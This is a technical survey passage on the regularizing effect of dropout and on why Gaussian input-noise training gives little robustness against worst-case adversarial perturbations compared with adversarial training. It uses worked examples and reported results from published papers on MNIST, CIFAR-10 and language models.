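In a network, dropout removes hidden units too, so each training step uses a different subnetwork. According to Helmbold and Long's summary, Baldi and Sadowski (2013) analysed linear networks and showed that a normalized geometric mean of the subnetworks approximates dropout in nonlinear ones. For a single logistic unit, this mean is easy to compute because it amounts to averaging the scores. If the subnetworks have scores 0 and 8, their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.9997. The geometric mean, normalized so that the two classes sum to 1, is 0.982, which is the prediction of the full unit with score 4. The ordinary average of the probabilities is 0.75.

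Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, found the exact penalty for a linear network with one hidden layer. Let vᵢ be the weights into hidden unit i and uᵢ the weights out of it. The unit's activation is vᵢ·x, so its noise has variance λ(vᵢ·x)² and moves the output along uᵢ. If the input features are uncorrelated and have a mean square of 1, (vᵢ·x)² averages to ‖vᵢ‖². The expected squared error therefore rises by

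λ Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖²

Weight decay would instead add the squared lengths of uᵢ and vᵢ. As with other multiplicative noise, multiplying uᵢ by a nonzero constant and dividing vᵢ by the same constant does not change the dropout penalty.

The penalty also favors equal contributions from the hidden units, because for numbers with a fixed total, the sum of squares is smallest when they are all equal. Mianjy and colleagues prove that the product ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖ is the same for every hidden unit at any global minimum. At such a minimum, the penalty equals λ/k times the squared nuclear norm of the network's overall matrix, where k is the number of hidden units and the nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values.

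A penalty on the nuclear norm lowers all the singular values by the same amount, setting to zero any that would otherwise become negative. Suppose the true matrix has singular values 4 and 1, and δ = 0.5. With two hidden units, the best network has singular values 2.67 and 0, so it does not represent the weaker direction. With 20 hidden units, it has 3.77 and 0.77. Adding units weakens the penalty because each unit then carries a smaller share of the output, so removing one changes the output less.

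Mianjy and colleagues simulated networks with 80 inputs and 120 outputs. Training with dropout reached the predicted minimum at both widths they tried, and the products quickly became equal.

### Deep networks and the analogy with weight decay

*Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (Helmbold and Long, 2016) showed that dropout's penalty resembles a squared-weight penalty even less in networks of ReLUs, and that dropout's penalty is negative in some cases.

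Their example has two inputs, two hidden ReLUs and one output, with every weight equal to 1. The inputs 1 and −1 cancel, so the network outputs 0, and with a target of 8 the squared error is 64. Dropout with δ = 0.5 is then applied to the inputs and the hidden units. If only the second input drops out, the first doubles to 2, each hidden unit outputs 4 after rescaling, and the network outputs 8. Of the 16 equally likely dropout patterns, one gives 8, two give 4 and the rest give 0. The expected squared error is 54, which is 10 less than without dropout, so the penalty is −10.

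The expected loss is exactly the squared error of the average output plus the variance of the output. Under dropout the average output is 1, which reduces the squared error from 64 to 49, while the variance adds only 5. The reduction has the same cause as the curvature term, which is that noise at a kink raises the average output. The penalty therefore depends on the label in a network with hidden ReLUs, unlike in a generalized linear model.

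The dropout penalty also differs from weight decay in how it grows with depth. Helmbold and Long prove that it can grow exponentially, while weight decay grows only about linearly. For example, suppose a chain of L units passes a signal of 1 to the output through weights of 1, with dropout at δ = 0.5 on each unit. The output is 2ᴸ when every unit survives and 0 otherwise. Its average is 1 and its variance is 2ᴸ − 1, which is 7 for three units and 1,023 for ten. The sum of squared weights is 3 for three units and 10 for ten.

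Researchers disagree about whether dropout prevents co-adaptation, the tendency of units to become useful only in combination with particular others. Hinton and colleagues gave preventing it as the reason for dropout. Helmbold and Long found that on some simple data sets dropout leads to negative weights even though the target is just the sum of the inputs, and they regard such weights as co-adaptation. Arora and colleagues disagree in *Dropout* (2020), arguing that dropout does prevent co-adaptation. The equal products in linear networks support them, since no hidden unit then matters more than another. The two sides also use different tests, since Helmbold and Long look at the signs of the weights, while equal products concern how much each unit contributes.

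### Does the penalty reproduce dropout?

A penalty describes only how dropout changes the average loss. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, call this the explicit effect and ask whether it accounts for all of dropout's benefit. To second order it is

½ · δ/(1−δ) · Σₖ Tr( Jₖᵀ H_out Jₖ D_k )

where k runs over the layers with dropout and D_k is a diagonal matrix of the layer's squared activations. The Jacobians Jₖ and the loss Hessian H_out are those from the penalty for Gaussian noise at every layer, but the variance of dropout noise replaces the constant σₖ². Wei and colleagues drop the curvature term here too. (Their printed factor has q − 1 in place of 1 − q, with q the drop probability, which would make the penalty negative.)

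The second-order formula adds the layers' effects, so it misses the exponential growth in the chain. It gives 3 and 10, while the full squared error is 7 and 1,023. Wide layers reduce this problem because the noise from many units partly averages out.

Dropout also makes the weight updates noisier, since each step uses one random mask per example instead of the average over all masks. To separate this from the effect of the explicit penalty, Wei and colleagues averaged the loss over several masks before each update, which reduces the noise but leaves the expected objective the same. If only the penalty mattered, the results should not have changed. But on two small text collections, the validation results of a recurrent network (an LSTM) became clearly worse as the number of masks rose. Adding artificial noise with the right covariance to the updates restored them.

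They then trained with the penalty itself instead of dropout. The table gives the best validation perplexity of an LSTM on Penn Treebank, a collection of about 890,000 words and punctuation marks. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next word, and lower is better.

| Training method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No dropout or penalty | about 120 |
| Squared-weight penalty, tuned | 112.04 |
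| Penalty with all outputs weighted equally, tuned | 108.76 |
| Explicit dropout penalty | 84.52 |
| Dropout | 73.76 |
| Explicit dropout penalty plus update noise | 72.99 |

The explicit penalty alone gives roughly three quarters of the improvement, and adding the noise accounts for the rest. Wei and colleagues took the penalty's strength from the derivation rather than tuning it, which makes the agreement more convincing. H_out matters, because a gradient penalty that weights all outputs equally, as for squared error, does little better here than penalizing the weights. For cross-entropy, H_out gives most weight to words with intermediate predicted probabilities.

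The importance of update noise depends on the amount of data. Averaging over several dropout masks reduces this noise. With two or four masks, averaging did not harm a Transformer-XL model trained on WikiText-103, which has about 103 million words and punctuation marks. On a fifth of the data, averaging over four masks raised perplexity from 46.05 to 47.40. On the full dataset, perplexity was 29.45 without regularization, 23.39 with dropout and 24.12 with the explicit penalty alone. The penalty is a good replacement for dropout at that size, but it makes training about three times slower.

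Other experiments show that neither masking noise nor a squared-weight penalty is enough by itself. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) tested a procedure that uses the same random masks as dropout but trains differently, and it performed about as well as training without dropout. This result is consistent with the penalty account, whose derivation assumes that training lowers the loss of the masked network itself.

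*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) fitted a squared-weight penalty to ten MNIST classifiers trained with a dropout rate of 0.3. It then retrained each from its original starting weights with the fitted penalty instead of dropout. The median test accuracy was 98.345 percent with dropout, 97.85 percent with the fitted penalty and 97.86 percent with neither. The fitted penalty did worse than dropout for all ten starting points.

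### Very wide networks

*Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (Chizat, Marion and Yesbay, 2025) suggests that the dropout penalty matters less as networks grow. The network's output is the average of n hidden units, and it is trained by gradient descent on the squared error. For a single training example, the penalty is λ/n times half the average squared unit output. At δ = 0.5 and n = 10,000, the strength λ/n is 0.0001, because the random deletions nearly cancel in the average.

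The noise does not cancel within a single unit, though. At each step, the unit receives either no update or one scaled up by 1/(1−δ). Chizat and colleagues prove that, for a fixed dropout rate and learning rate, dropout in the infinite-width limit amounts to computing the gradient of the full network and then updating a random subset of the units. This adds no penalty on the function. They argue that dropout may help by letting some features take larger steps than the sharpness of the loss would otherwise allow.

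The penalty remains in the limit only if the number of active units per step stays bounded as the width grows, which requires the learning rate to shrink at least as fast as 1/n. Chizat and colleagues call such rates impractical and suggest adding the penalty to the loss directly.

These results seem to conflict with the language-model experiments, where the explicit penalty replaced most of dropout's benefit, but the settings differ. The theorem concerns infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, whose units have smooth, bounded outputs and whose final output is an average over units. The language models had many layers of finite width, used cross-entropy, and did not average their units in this way. *Explicit Dropout* (2026) also warns that the penalty for two-layer networks has limitations when extended to attention-based architectures. It is still uncertain how much of dropout's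 effect in today's large models comes from a penalty.

### What the penalty implies for perturbed inputs

Dropout on the inputs penalizes each derivative in proportion to the square of the corresponding input, whereas Gaussian input noise penalizes the gradient equally in every direction. Dropout therefore limits the effect of proportional changes, such as deleting a feature, but not always the effect of adding one.

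In the first example, x = (1, 3) and β = (0.5, 0.2). Changing these to x = (0.01, 3) and β = (10, 0.2) lowers the penalty at δ = 0.5 from 0.305 to 0.185, but raises the length of the gradient from 0.54 to 10. A perturbation of length 0.1 can then change the output by up to 1, compared with 0.054 before. If a feature is small throughout the training data, dropout allows it a large weight that an attacker can exploit. In the text example, inserting word B into a document that lacks it raises the score by 4.1, and dropout never simulates this during training because it only deletes words.

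Dropout should help instead when several features carry the same information. For x = (1, 1), the weights (8, 0) and (4, 4) both give a score of 8, but the exact penalty is 0.346 for the first and 0.173 for the second. Spreading the weight also reduces the length of the score's gradient from 8 to 5.66, and with it the largest change in the score that a perturbation of a given length can cause.

Dropout on the hidden layer has a similar effect in a linear network with uncorrelated inputs of equal scale. The network's overall matrix is its Jacobian with respect to the input, whose largest singular value determines the worst-case change in the output. In the example with two hidden units, dropout reduces this value from 4 to 2.67 but also makes the network fit the target less well. With 20 hidden units, the value falls only to 3.77.

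The experiments by Wager and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues, like the MNIST comparison, measured performance on unmodified data, so they do not test these predictions. The calculations give no reason to expect dropout to protect against small, deliberately chosen perturbations in general, because its penalty can be low while the input gradient is large.

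## Why random noise and worst-case perturbations differ by the square root of the dimension

Gaussian input noise protects poorly against an attacker, even though, unlike dropout, it penalizes the gradient equally in every direction. This is because a random vector in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any particular direction, including the one an attacker would choose. When the loss is roughly linear near an input with d dimensions, a random perturbation typically has about 1/√d of the effect of the worst perturbation of the same length. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072, so the ratio is about 1/55.

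### The mean and the maximum of the loss

To leading order, input-noise training and adversarial training with radius ε have the objectives

mean of L(x + ξ) ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) Tr H

maximum of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖\*

where H is the Hessian of the loss and Tr H is the Laplacian from the small-noise expansion. Noise averages away the gradient term, but an attacker always goes uphill, so for the attacker this term is the main part of the increase.

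The dual norm ‖·‖\* is the largest value of ∇L·δ over all δ of size 1, so it depends on how we measure size. Under the ℓ2 norm (ordinary length), the best δ points along the gradient, and the dual norm is the gradient's length. Under the ℓ∞ norm (the largest change to any coordinate), the best δ changes every coordinate by the full amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, and the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. For a loss gradient of (8, 3) and ε = 0.1, the attacker gains 0.85 under the ℓ2 norm and 1.1 under the ℓ∞ norm.

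Suppose that the loss is linear near x, its gradient has length 1, the input has d = 3,072 dimensions, and every perturbation has length 0.5. The worst perturbation points along the gradient and raises the loss by 0.5. A perturbation in a random direction changes the loss by 0.5 times the component of a random unit vector along the gradient. The squared components of a unit vector add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d, so a typical component has size 1/√d. The typical change is therefore 0.5/√3,072, or about 0.009, and half the time it lowers the loss.

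Larger changes are possible but very rare. The probability that a random direction produces at least half of the worst-case increase is below 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Among a million random perturbations, the largest increase in loss would be about 0.044, less than a tenth of what the attacker gets from a single gradient calculation.

### What each objective penalizes

In linear regression both objectives have exact formulas. Write r for the error w·x − y. A perturbation changes the squared error to (r + w·δ)². The attacker can make w·δ anything between −ε‖w‖ and ε‖w‖, and will give it the same sign as r. This leads to

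noise: r² + σ²‖w‖²

attacker: (|r| + ε‖w‖)² = r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖ + ε²‖w‖²

The attacker's middle term comes from the cross term that noise averages away. Setting σ = ε/√d gives the noise a typical length of ε, so the two perturbations can be compared at equal length. With ‖w‖ = 1, ε = 0.5 and d = 3,072, an example with r = 0.1 has a squared error of 0.01. Noise raises it to 0.0101 on average, and the attacker raises it to 0.36.

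The noise penalty also does less to shrink the gradient as the gradient gets smaller. With the error held at 1 and a loss of half the squared error, the noise penalty is (σ²/2)‖∇f‖² and the attacker's first-order gain is ε‖∇f‖. Reducing the gradient's length from 1 to 0.9 lowers the noise penalty by 0.095σ², but reducing it from 0.1 to 0 lowers the penalty by only 0.005σ². The attacker's gain falls by 0.1ε in both cases. Training balances the penalty against the fit to the data, so noise does little to shrink gradients that are already small, even if an attacker can still exploit them.

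The loss can also have curvature concentrated in a few directions, which the trace does not show. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along its principal directions. Noise of typical length ε adds ε²/2 times their average to the loss, while an attacker who moves a distance ε along the sharpest direction adds ε²/2 times the largest. If one eigenvalue is 8 and the other 3,071 are zero, the average is 0.0026. At ε = 0.5, noise adds about 0.0003 and the attacker adds 1, which is 3,072 times as much. If all the eigenvalues were 0.0026, noise and the attacker would both add about 0.0003.

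A single sharp direction occurs even in a linear model. The Hessian of half its squared error with respect to the input has exactly one nonzero eigenvalue, ‖w‖², in the direction of w. For cross-entropy with K classes, the part of the Hessian that remains after Bishop's argument has at most K − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. With ten classes and 3,072 inputs, the largest eigenvalue is at least 341 times the average of all 3,072.

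### Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's argument

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too linearly, not because they are highly nonlinear. If an attacker may change each of d coordinates by up to ε, and the weights of a linear model have average magnitude m, the output can change by as much as εmd, which grows with d even when ε is fixed. They based an attack on this argument, the fast gradient sign method, which computes the loss gradient once and moves every coordinate by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.

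Random changes have a much smaller effect than worst-case changes of the same size. If every weight has magnitude m and each coordinate changes by +ε or −ε at random, the output typically changes by εm√d. With ε = 8/255, a common limit for images, d = 3,072 and a weight vector of length 1, the attack changes the output by 1.74 and random signs change it by about 0.03. If the model used only one coordinate, both changes would be the same size.

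"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" calls zero-mean noise "very inefficient" as a defence because the average dot product of the noise with any fixed vector is zero. Noise therefore often leaves an example no harder to classify, and sometimes makes it easier. This is consistent with Bishop's result that noise has a regularizing effect, because that effect comes from the average squared dot product, which is small when the noise is spread over many coordinates.

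"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested whether training with noise protects against worst-case perturbations, using MNIST and maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. The attack changed each pixel by up to ε = 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4 percent of the attacked images. Training with random changes of ±ε to each pixel gave an error of 86.2 percent, and training with uniform noise between −ε and ε gave 90.4 percent. Adversarial training of a larger network reduced the error to 17.9 percent. The difference in network size means this comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, but the noise results alone show almost no benefit. The attack takes only one step, so the adversarially trained network's error may be higher under a stronger attack.

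For logistic regression with labels y = ±1, the worst-case loss has an exact form,

ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

where b is the constant term. (Their printed version also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by the label, which would reward large weights on half the examples.) The term ε‖w‖₁ sits inside the loss, so it has little effect once y(w·x + b), the margin, is much larger than ε‖w‖₁. An ordinary ℓ1 penalty stays in force however good the margin is. In their MNIST experiments, an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network with more than 5 percent error on the training set.

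The noise penalty also fades as predictions become confident, even while they remain vulnerable to worst-case perturbations. Take a logistic model with ‖w‖ = 10 and an example with a margin of 5. The clean loss is 0.0067, and noise of typical length 0.5 adds less than 0.00003. A worst-case perturbation of the same length can reduce the margin to zero and raise the loss to 0.69.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the explanation that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear. If that explanation were right, an image and its attacked version should lie in the same linear region of a ReLU network. They usually lie in different regions, and the network is much less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. This means that ε times the gradient can be a poor estimate of the damage. The √d comparison can still hold, because a change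 of class depends on the shape of the boundary between classes, which can be nearly flat even if the network's slope changes many times between the image and the boundary.

### Random subspaces and curved boundaries

*Robustness of classifiers* works with that boundary directly. It generalizes an earlier result for linear classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. As before, the attacker looks for the shortest label-changing perturbation within a random subspace of dimension m. Let D be the distance from the input to the boundary. For a linear classifier the shortest perturbation in the subspace has length close to

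D√(d/m)

Let n be the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. Moving a distance t within the subspace brings the input closer to the boundary by at most t times the length of n's projection onto the subspace. The squared length of that projection averages m/d, because the subspace captures m of the d equally important coordinates. The attacker therefore has to travel a distance of about √(d/m) D.

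If a perturbation must lie in a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, the shortest one that changes the classification is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one overall. This factor is 1 when m = d. When m = 1, it is of order √d but varies a lot from one random line to another. When m is at least 250, its square stays within about 0.8 to 1.3 times d/m, with high probability. An attacker restricted to a random 1 percent of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the shortest one overall, which may still be too faint to see.

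For a curved boundary, the formula holds if the curvature is small enough. The paper measures curvature by the radius of the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary while touching it at a given point. Let R be the smallest such radius over the whole boundary. The formula holds if R is at least about 5d/m times D, multiplied by a factor that is close to 1 when m is large.

The ratio d/m appears because a restricted perturbation moves far sideways. Over a sideways distance of D√(d/m), a boundary of radius R bends away by about D²d/(2mR), which must be small compared with D. For d = 3,072 and m = 250, the condition requires R to be at least about 79D. Under the theorem, the shortest restricted perturbation for a pair of classes is then between 2.8D and 5.7D, with probability at least 80 percent. The flat-boundary formula gives 3.5D.

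The theorem's estimate was close to the measured values. On 1,000 test images for each of four networks, with data sets including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the ratio of the measured length to D√(d/m) averaged between 1.00 and 1.10, even when m was only 1 percent of d. The standard deviation was as high as 0.34 on MNIST. Two-dimensional slices through the boundaries also looked nearly flat except where three classes met. This supports the curvature assumption but doesn't verify it, because the theorem concerns every direction and each slice shows only two.

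### From an error rate to a distance

The same geometry relates the error rate under noise to the distance of the nearest error. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the half-space model, in which the errors near an input x fill everything beyond a flat boundary at distance D. The noisy input x + ξ is an error when n·ξ is at least D. Since n has length 1, n·ξ is a single Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ, whatever the dimension. The error rate is therefore Φ(−D/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below z. Solving for D gives

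D = −σΦ⁻¹(error rate)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. It is negative for error rates below one half, so D is positive.

For an error rate of 1 percent, Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, so at σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away. With d = 3,072, the noise has a typical length of σ√d = 5.54, about 24 times that distance.

Reducing the error rate moves the boundary away only slowly.

| Error rate in noise | Distance at σ = 0.1 | Distance at σ = 0.25 |
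|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 0.0001% | 0.48 | 1.19 |

At σ = 0.1, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 3.5 million for the nearest error to be at distance 0.5. At σ = 0.25, it would only have to fall to 2.3 percent. Low error under strong noise is therefore much better evidence of worst-case robustness than very low error under weak noise, provided the half-space model holds. Ford and colleagues tested that model on trained networks.

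### What the isoperimetric inequality bounds

The half-space formula assumes a flat boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the error set, but it answers a different question. Take all the noisy copies x + ξ of one input, and suppose a fraction below one half are errors. Then the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most

−σΦ⁻¹(error rate)

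with equality when the errors fill a half-space. This is the same expression as before, and it also gives the certified radius in randomized smoothing. A more general version says that the fraction of noisy copies within ε of an error is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(error rate) + ε/σ). For a 1 percent error rate at σ = 0.1, at least 9 percent of noisy copies lie within 0.1 of an error, half lie within 0.23, and 99.6 percent lie within 0.5.

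The inequality does not imply anything this strong about the clean input x. Suppose the errors are all the points more than 5.71 from x, with d = 3,072 and σ = 0.1 as before. About 1 percent of the noisy copies fall outside this sphere, so the error rate is about 1 percent. The median copy lies 5.54 from x and only 0.17 from the nearest error, as the inequality requires, but x is 5.71 from the nearest error.

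The clean input can also be much closer to an error than 0.23. A tiny ball of errors at distance 0.05 from x would add almost nothing to the error rate, because noise would almost never land in it. The error rate alone is therefore consistent with any distance from nearly zero to 5.71, and getting 0.23 requires the half-space model.

### Between the mean and the maximum

A training objective can also lie between the mean and the maximum. One family, which *Probabilistically Robust Learning* compares with its own method, uses the tilted loss

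(1/t) ln( mean of exp(t·L(x + ξ)) )

which approaches the mean as t goes to zero and the maximum as t goes to infinity. For a linear loss and Gaussian noise it equals L + (t/2)σ²‖∇L‖². In the earlier example, with a gradient of length 1 and noise of typical length 0.5, t would have to be about 12,300 for the added term to match the attacker's gain of 0.5. Such values are hard to use, because the gradients of the objective become unstable in deep networks when t is large.

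In *Robustness between the worst and average case*, Rice, Bair and colleagues use the q-norm of the loss L, which is the mean of L^q, raised to the power 1/q. The q-norm is the mean loss when q = 1 and approaches the maximum as q grows. Suppose the loss is 10 on one in a million perturbations and 0.1 on the rest. The q-norm is then 0.10 for q = 1, 2.5 for q = 10 and 8.7 for q = 100. But 500 random perturbations would almost certainly miss the bad ones and give an estimate of 0.1 for every q.

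They solve this by sampling high-loss perturbations more often. Let z(t) be the mean of L^t over the perturbations. The derivative of ln z(t) is the average of ln L when perturbations are drawn with probability proportional to L^t. Since z(0) = 1, integrating this derivative from 0 to q and dividing by q gives the logarithm of the q-norm of L. The algorithm therefore raises t gradually from 0 to q, draws a perturbation at each step by a method that follows the loss gradient, and returns the geometric mean of the resulting losses.

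The table gives their estimates for CIFAR-10, where each pixel value could change by up to 0.03. The last column is the loss under a strong iterative attack.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random perturbations | 0.405 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

For the ordinary network, plain sampling with the same number of steps estimated the q = 1,000 value at only 1.216. Training with random perturbations gave the lowest mean loss but barely reduced the loss under attack, while adversarial training made the loss almost independent of q. Rice and colleagues also trained MNIST networks on the q-norm. With q = 1,000, the loss under attack fell to 1.65, compared with 7.36 for random perturbations and 0.27 for adversarial training. Each training example needed 50 steps,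 which they found made training on CIFAR-10 difficult.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* ignores the worst fraction ρ of perturbations and minimizes the largest loss among the rest. That loss is hard to optimize, so the training algorithm minimizes an upper bound on it, the average loss over the worst fraction ρ, which is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). For each example, the algorithm samples perturbations, adjusts a threshold until a fraction ρ of the losses exceed it, and then updates the weights to reduce the excess.

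The paper shows that this kind of robustness reduces accuracy very little in high dimensions. For two Gaussian classes and linear classifiers, the gap between the best achievable error with and without the robustness requirement shrinks like 1/√d for any fixed ρ above zero, but does not shrink at ρ = 0, which is full worst-case robustness. The √d factor explains both results. In the linear example, with perturbations of length up to 0.5, ignoring the worst 1 percent reduces the largest increase from 0.5 to 0.021. Because the requirement is so weak, meeting it reduces accuracy very little but also gives little protection from an attacker.

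Their CIFAR-10 results show the same pattern. The figures are percentages of test images, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value.

| Training | Clean | Random changes | Attack | Correct under at least 99% of random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random perturbations | 94.21 | 91.15 | 1.08 | 79.19 |
| CVaR | 93.82 | 93.77 | 0.71 | 88.55 |
| Adversarial | 84.38 | 84.15 | 47.07 | 82.32 |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 229 trained networks in *PRBench* and concluded instead that adversarial training usually gives the best robustness to random perturbations as well. They also question the last column of the table above, because the code behind it includes images that the network misclassifies even without a perturbation, whereas they count only images that it classifies correctly. On CIFAR-10, with random changes of up to 0.03, the network still classifies 98.0 percent of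 those images correctly under at least 99 percent of the changes after adversarial training, compared with 94.9 percent after training with uniform noise and 92.6 percent after CVaR training.

The ranking depends on the denominator, because adversarial training classifies only 83.8 percent of clean images correctly, against 94.2 percent for noise training. As a share of all test images, the figures become about 82 percent for adversarial training, 89 percent for noise training and 83 percent for CVaR training. Adversarial training does lead when the noise is stronger than in training. With random changes of up to 0.12, it classifies about 80 percent of all images correctly on average, against 66 percent for noise training. Under strong attacks, noise and CVaR training both fall to about zero with either denominator.

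*On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) calls an opponent who draws perturbations at random a "lazy adversary". An objective can use adversarial examples and still assume such an opponent. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, derive a lower bound on the probability that a classifier stays correct under Gaussian noise. They maximize it by sampling adversarial examples and weighting each in proportion to exp(−cL), where L is the example's loss and c is a constant, so the examples with the highest loss count least.

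Their bound simplifies to 1 minus the ratio of the mean noisy loss to the smallest loss at any misclassified point. With cross-entropy, that smallest loss is at least ln 2, since the correct class then has probability at most one half. A mean noisy loss of 0.05 thus guarantees that at least 92.8 percent of noisy inputs are classified correctly. Raising this guarantee means lowering the mean loss under noise, which is the objective of input-noise training. Their exact gradient formula confirms this, because its weights cancel the preference for high-loss examples and leave the ordinary average over noise. They report that the method consistently improves robustness to random perturbations. Since the exact objective is the same, any advantage over noise training would have to come from using a limited number of samples.

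## What happens when noise-trained networks are attacked

Training with Gaussian noise usually moves a network's errors only slightly further from its inputs, and strong attacks still find them. Researchers proposed it as a defence in 2017 because it takes far less computation than adversarial training. Later experiments measured its small benefit and how closely a network's error rate on noisy inputs predicts the distance to the nearest error.

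### Gaussian noise as a defence

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks on ten noisy copies of each image, with σ = 0.3 on MNIST and σ = 0.05 on CIFAR-10. Some of their networks also used a bounded ReLU, which caps each unit's output at 1. They argued that adversarial training strengthens a network in roughly one direction per image, while random noise covers many directions and teaches the network to lose confidence gradually. However, only about 1/√d of the length of d-dimensional noise falls along the direction an attacker would choose.

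Their own tests looked promising. In one, they increased the step of the fast gradient sign method until the predicted class changed. Noise training more than doubled the average perturbation needed to do this, from 0.202 to 0.440 of the image's norm. On MNIST it also reduced the average norm of the loss gradient from 0.0609 to 0.0244, as expected from the gradient penalty.

A one-step attack can exaggerate the robustness gained from noise training, because it follows a gradient computed only once, at the clean image. If training turned that gradient 60 degrees away from the shortest path to a flat decision boundary, an attacker following it would have to go twice as far to reach the boundary, even if the boundary had not moved. Multi-step attacks recompute the gradient and correct the direction. When Zantedeschi and colleagues transferred attacks from another CIFAR-10 network, noise training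 raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 51.6 to 60.0 percent, but lowered it slightly under three multi-step attacks, for example from 77.8 to 76.8 percent.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, rebuilt the defence from its description and attacked it directly. Their attack minimizes the squared length of the perturbation plus a term that stays positive until the network predicts a randomly chosen wrong class. It succeeded on every image. The table gives the average perturbation length over 1,000 test images.

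| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Bounded ReLU | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Noise training | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Noise training and bounded ReLU | 2.58 | 0.67 |

Noise alone increased the distance by 30 percent on MNIST and 18 percent on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner add that adversarial training increases it by much more.

The √d comparison helps explain the small gain. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.05 has a typical length of 2.8, five times the average distance to an error in the ordinary network. But the average distance to an error is also about 11σ, so under the half-space model fewer than one noisy copy in 10²⁸ would cross the boundary. Training on a typical image therefore almost never produces an error that would push the boundary back.

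Li, Wang and colleagues described the original defence as ineffective in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) and kept the noise at prediction time instead. The original defence still circulated widely. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the documentation of a software library for attacks and defences, includes it and lists its independence from the attack strategy as an advantage.

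### Noise combined with smaller logits

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested noise training against projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps to increase the loss and brings the image back within the allowed distance after each one. On MNIST, with 40 steps and changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, an ordinary network had almost no accuracy. Noise training alone raised this to about 25 percent, while adversarial training reached 93.2 percent.

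Kannan and colleagues then added logit squeezing, a penalty on the size of the logits, to training with noise. Accuracy under the attack rose to 86.4 percent, with a small fraction of the computation that adversarial training requires. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) claimed in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* that such combinations could replace adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, their networks kept about 50 percent accuracy under an iterative attack, compared with about 47 percent for adversarial training.

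To explain this, they approximated the network as linear. The smallest change per pixel that moves an image from class y to class k is then

(z_y − z_k) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖₁

where z_y and z_k are the logits. With a logit gap of 4 and a gradient gap of 40, for example, the attacker must change each pixel by 0.1. Noise training alone mainly widened the logit gap and reduced the gradient gap slightly. Combining it with label smoothing, which replaces the certain training labels with less certain ones, reduced the gradient gap sharply. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the penalties flatten the network only near the training images, and that noise extends the flat region outwards.

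Small logits alone give no protection, because dividing every logit by ten divides both gaps in the formula by ten and leaves the distance unchanged. In an MNIST run with logit squeezing but no noise, Shafahi and colleagues measured zero accuracy under attack.

There is also reason to doubt the large gains from the combinations. If the loss is nearly flat or very bumpy around an image, an attack may miss errors close by, a problem called gradient masking. According to *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a 2018 study of the loss surface found that logit squeezing seems to mask gradients instead of improving robustness. The 50 percent figure is therefore best read as an upper limit, since a stronger attack could lower it.

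### How closely errors follow the half-space line

Ford and colleagues asked whether adversarial examples lie closer to images than the error rate in noise would suggest. On CIFAR-10 they compared networks trained normally, with noise and adversarially. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, they compared only ordinary and noise-trained networks because they had no robust adversarially trained network to test. For each training image they drew σ at random between 0 and 0.4 and added noise of that strength.

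For each test image they estimated the σ at which the network misclassifies 1 percent of noisy copies, and the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find, up to a limit of 1. The half-space model predicts that the distance is 2.33 times this σ. Most points fell close to the predicted line for both data sets and all kinds of training. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

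Noise training and adversarial training both increased the tolerable σ and the distance to the nearest error on average. Noise training had more effect on the tolerable σ, and adversarial training had more effect on the distance. PGD can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter than those it found.

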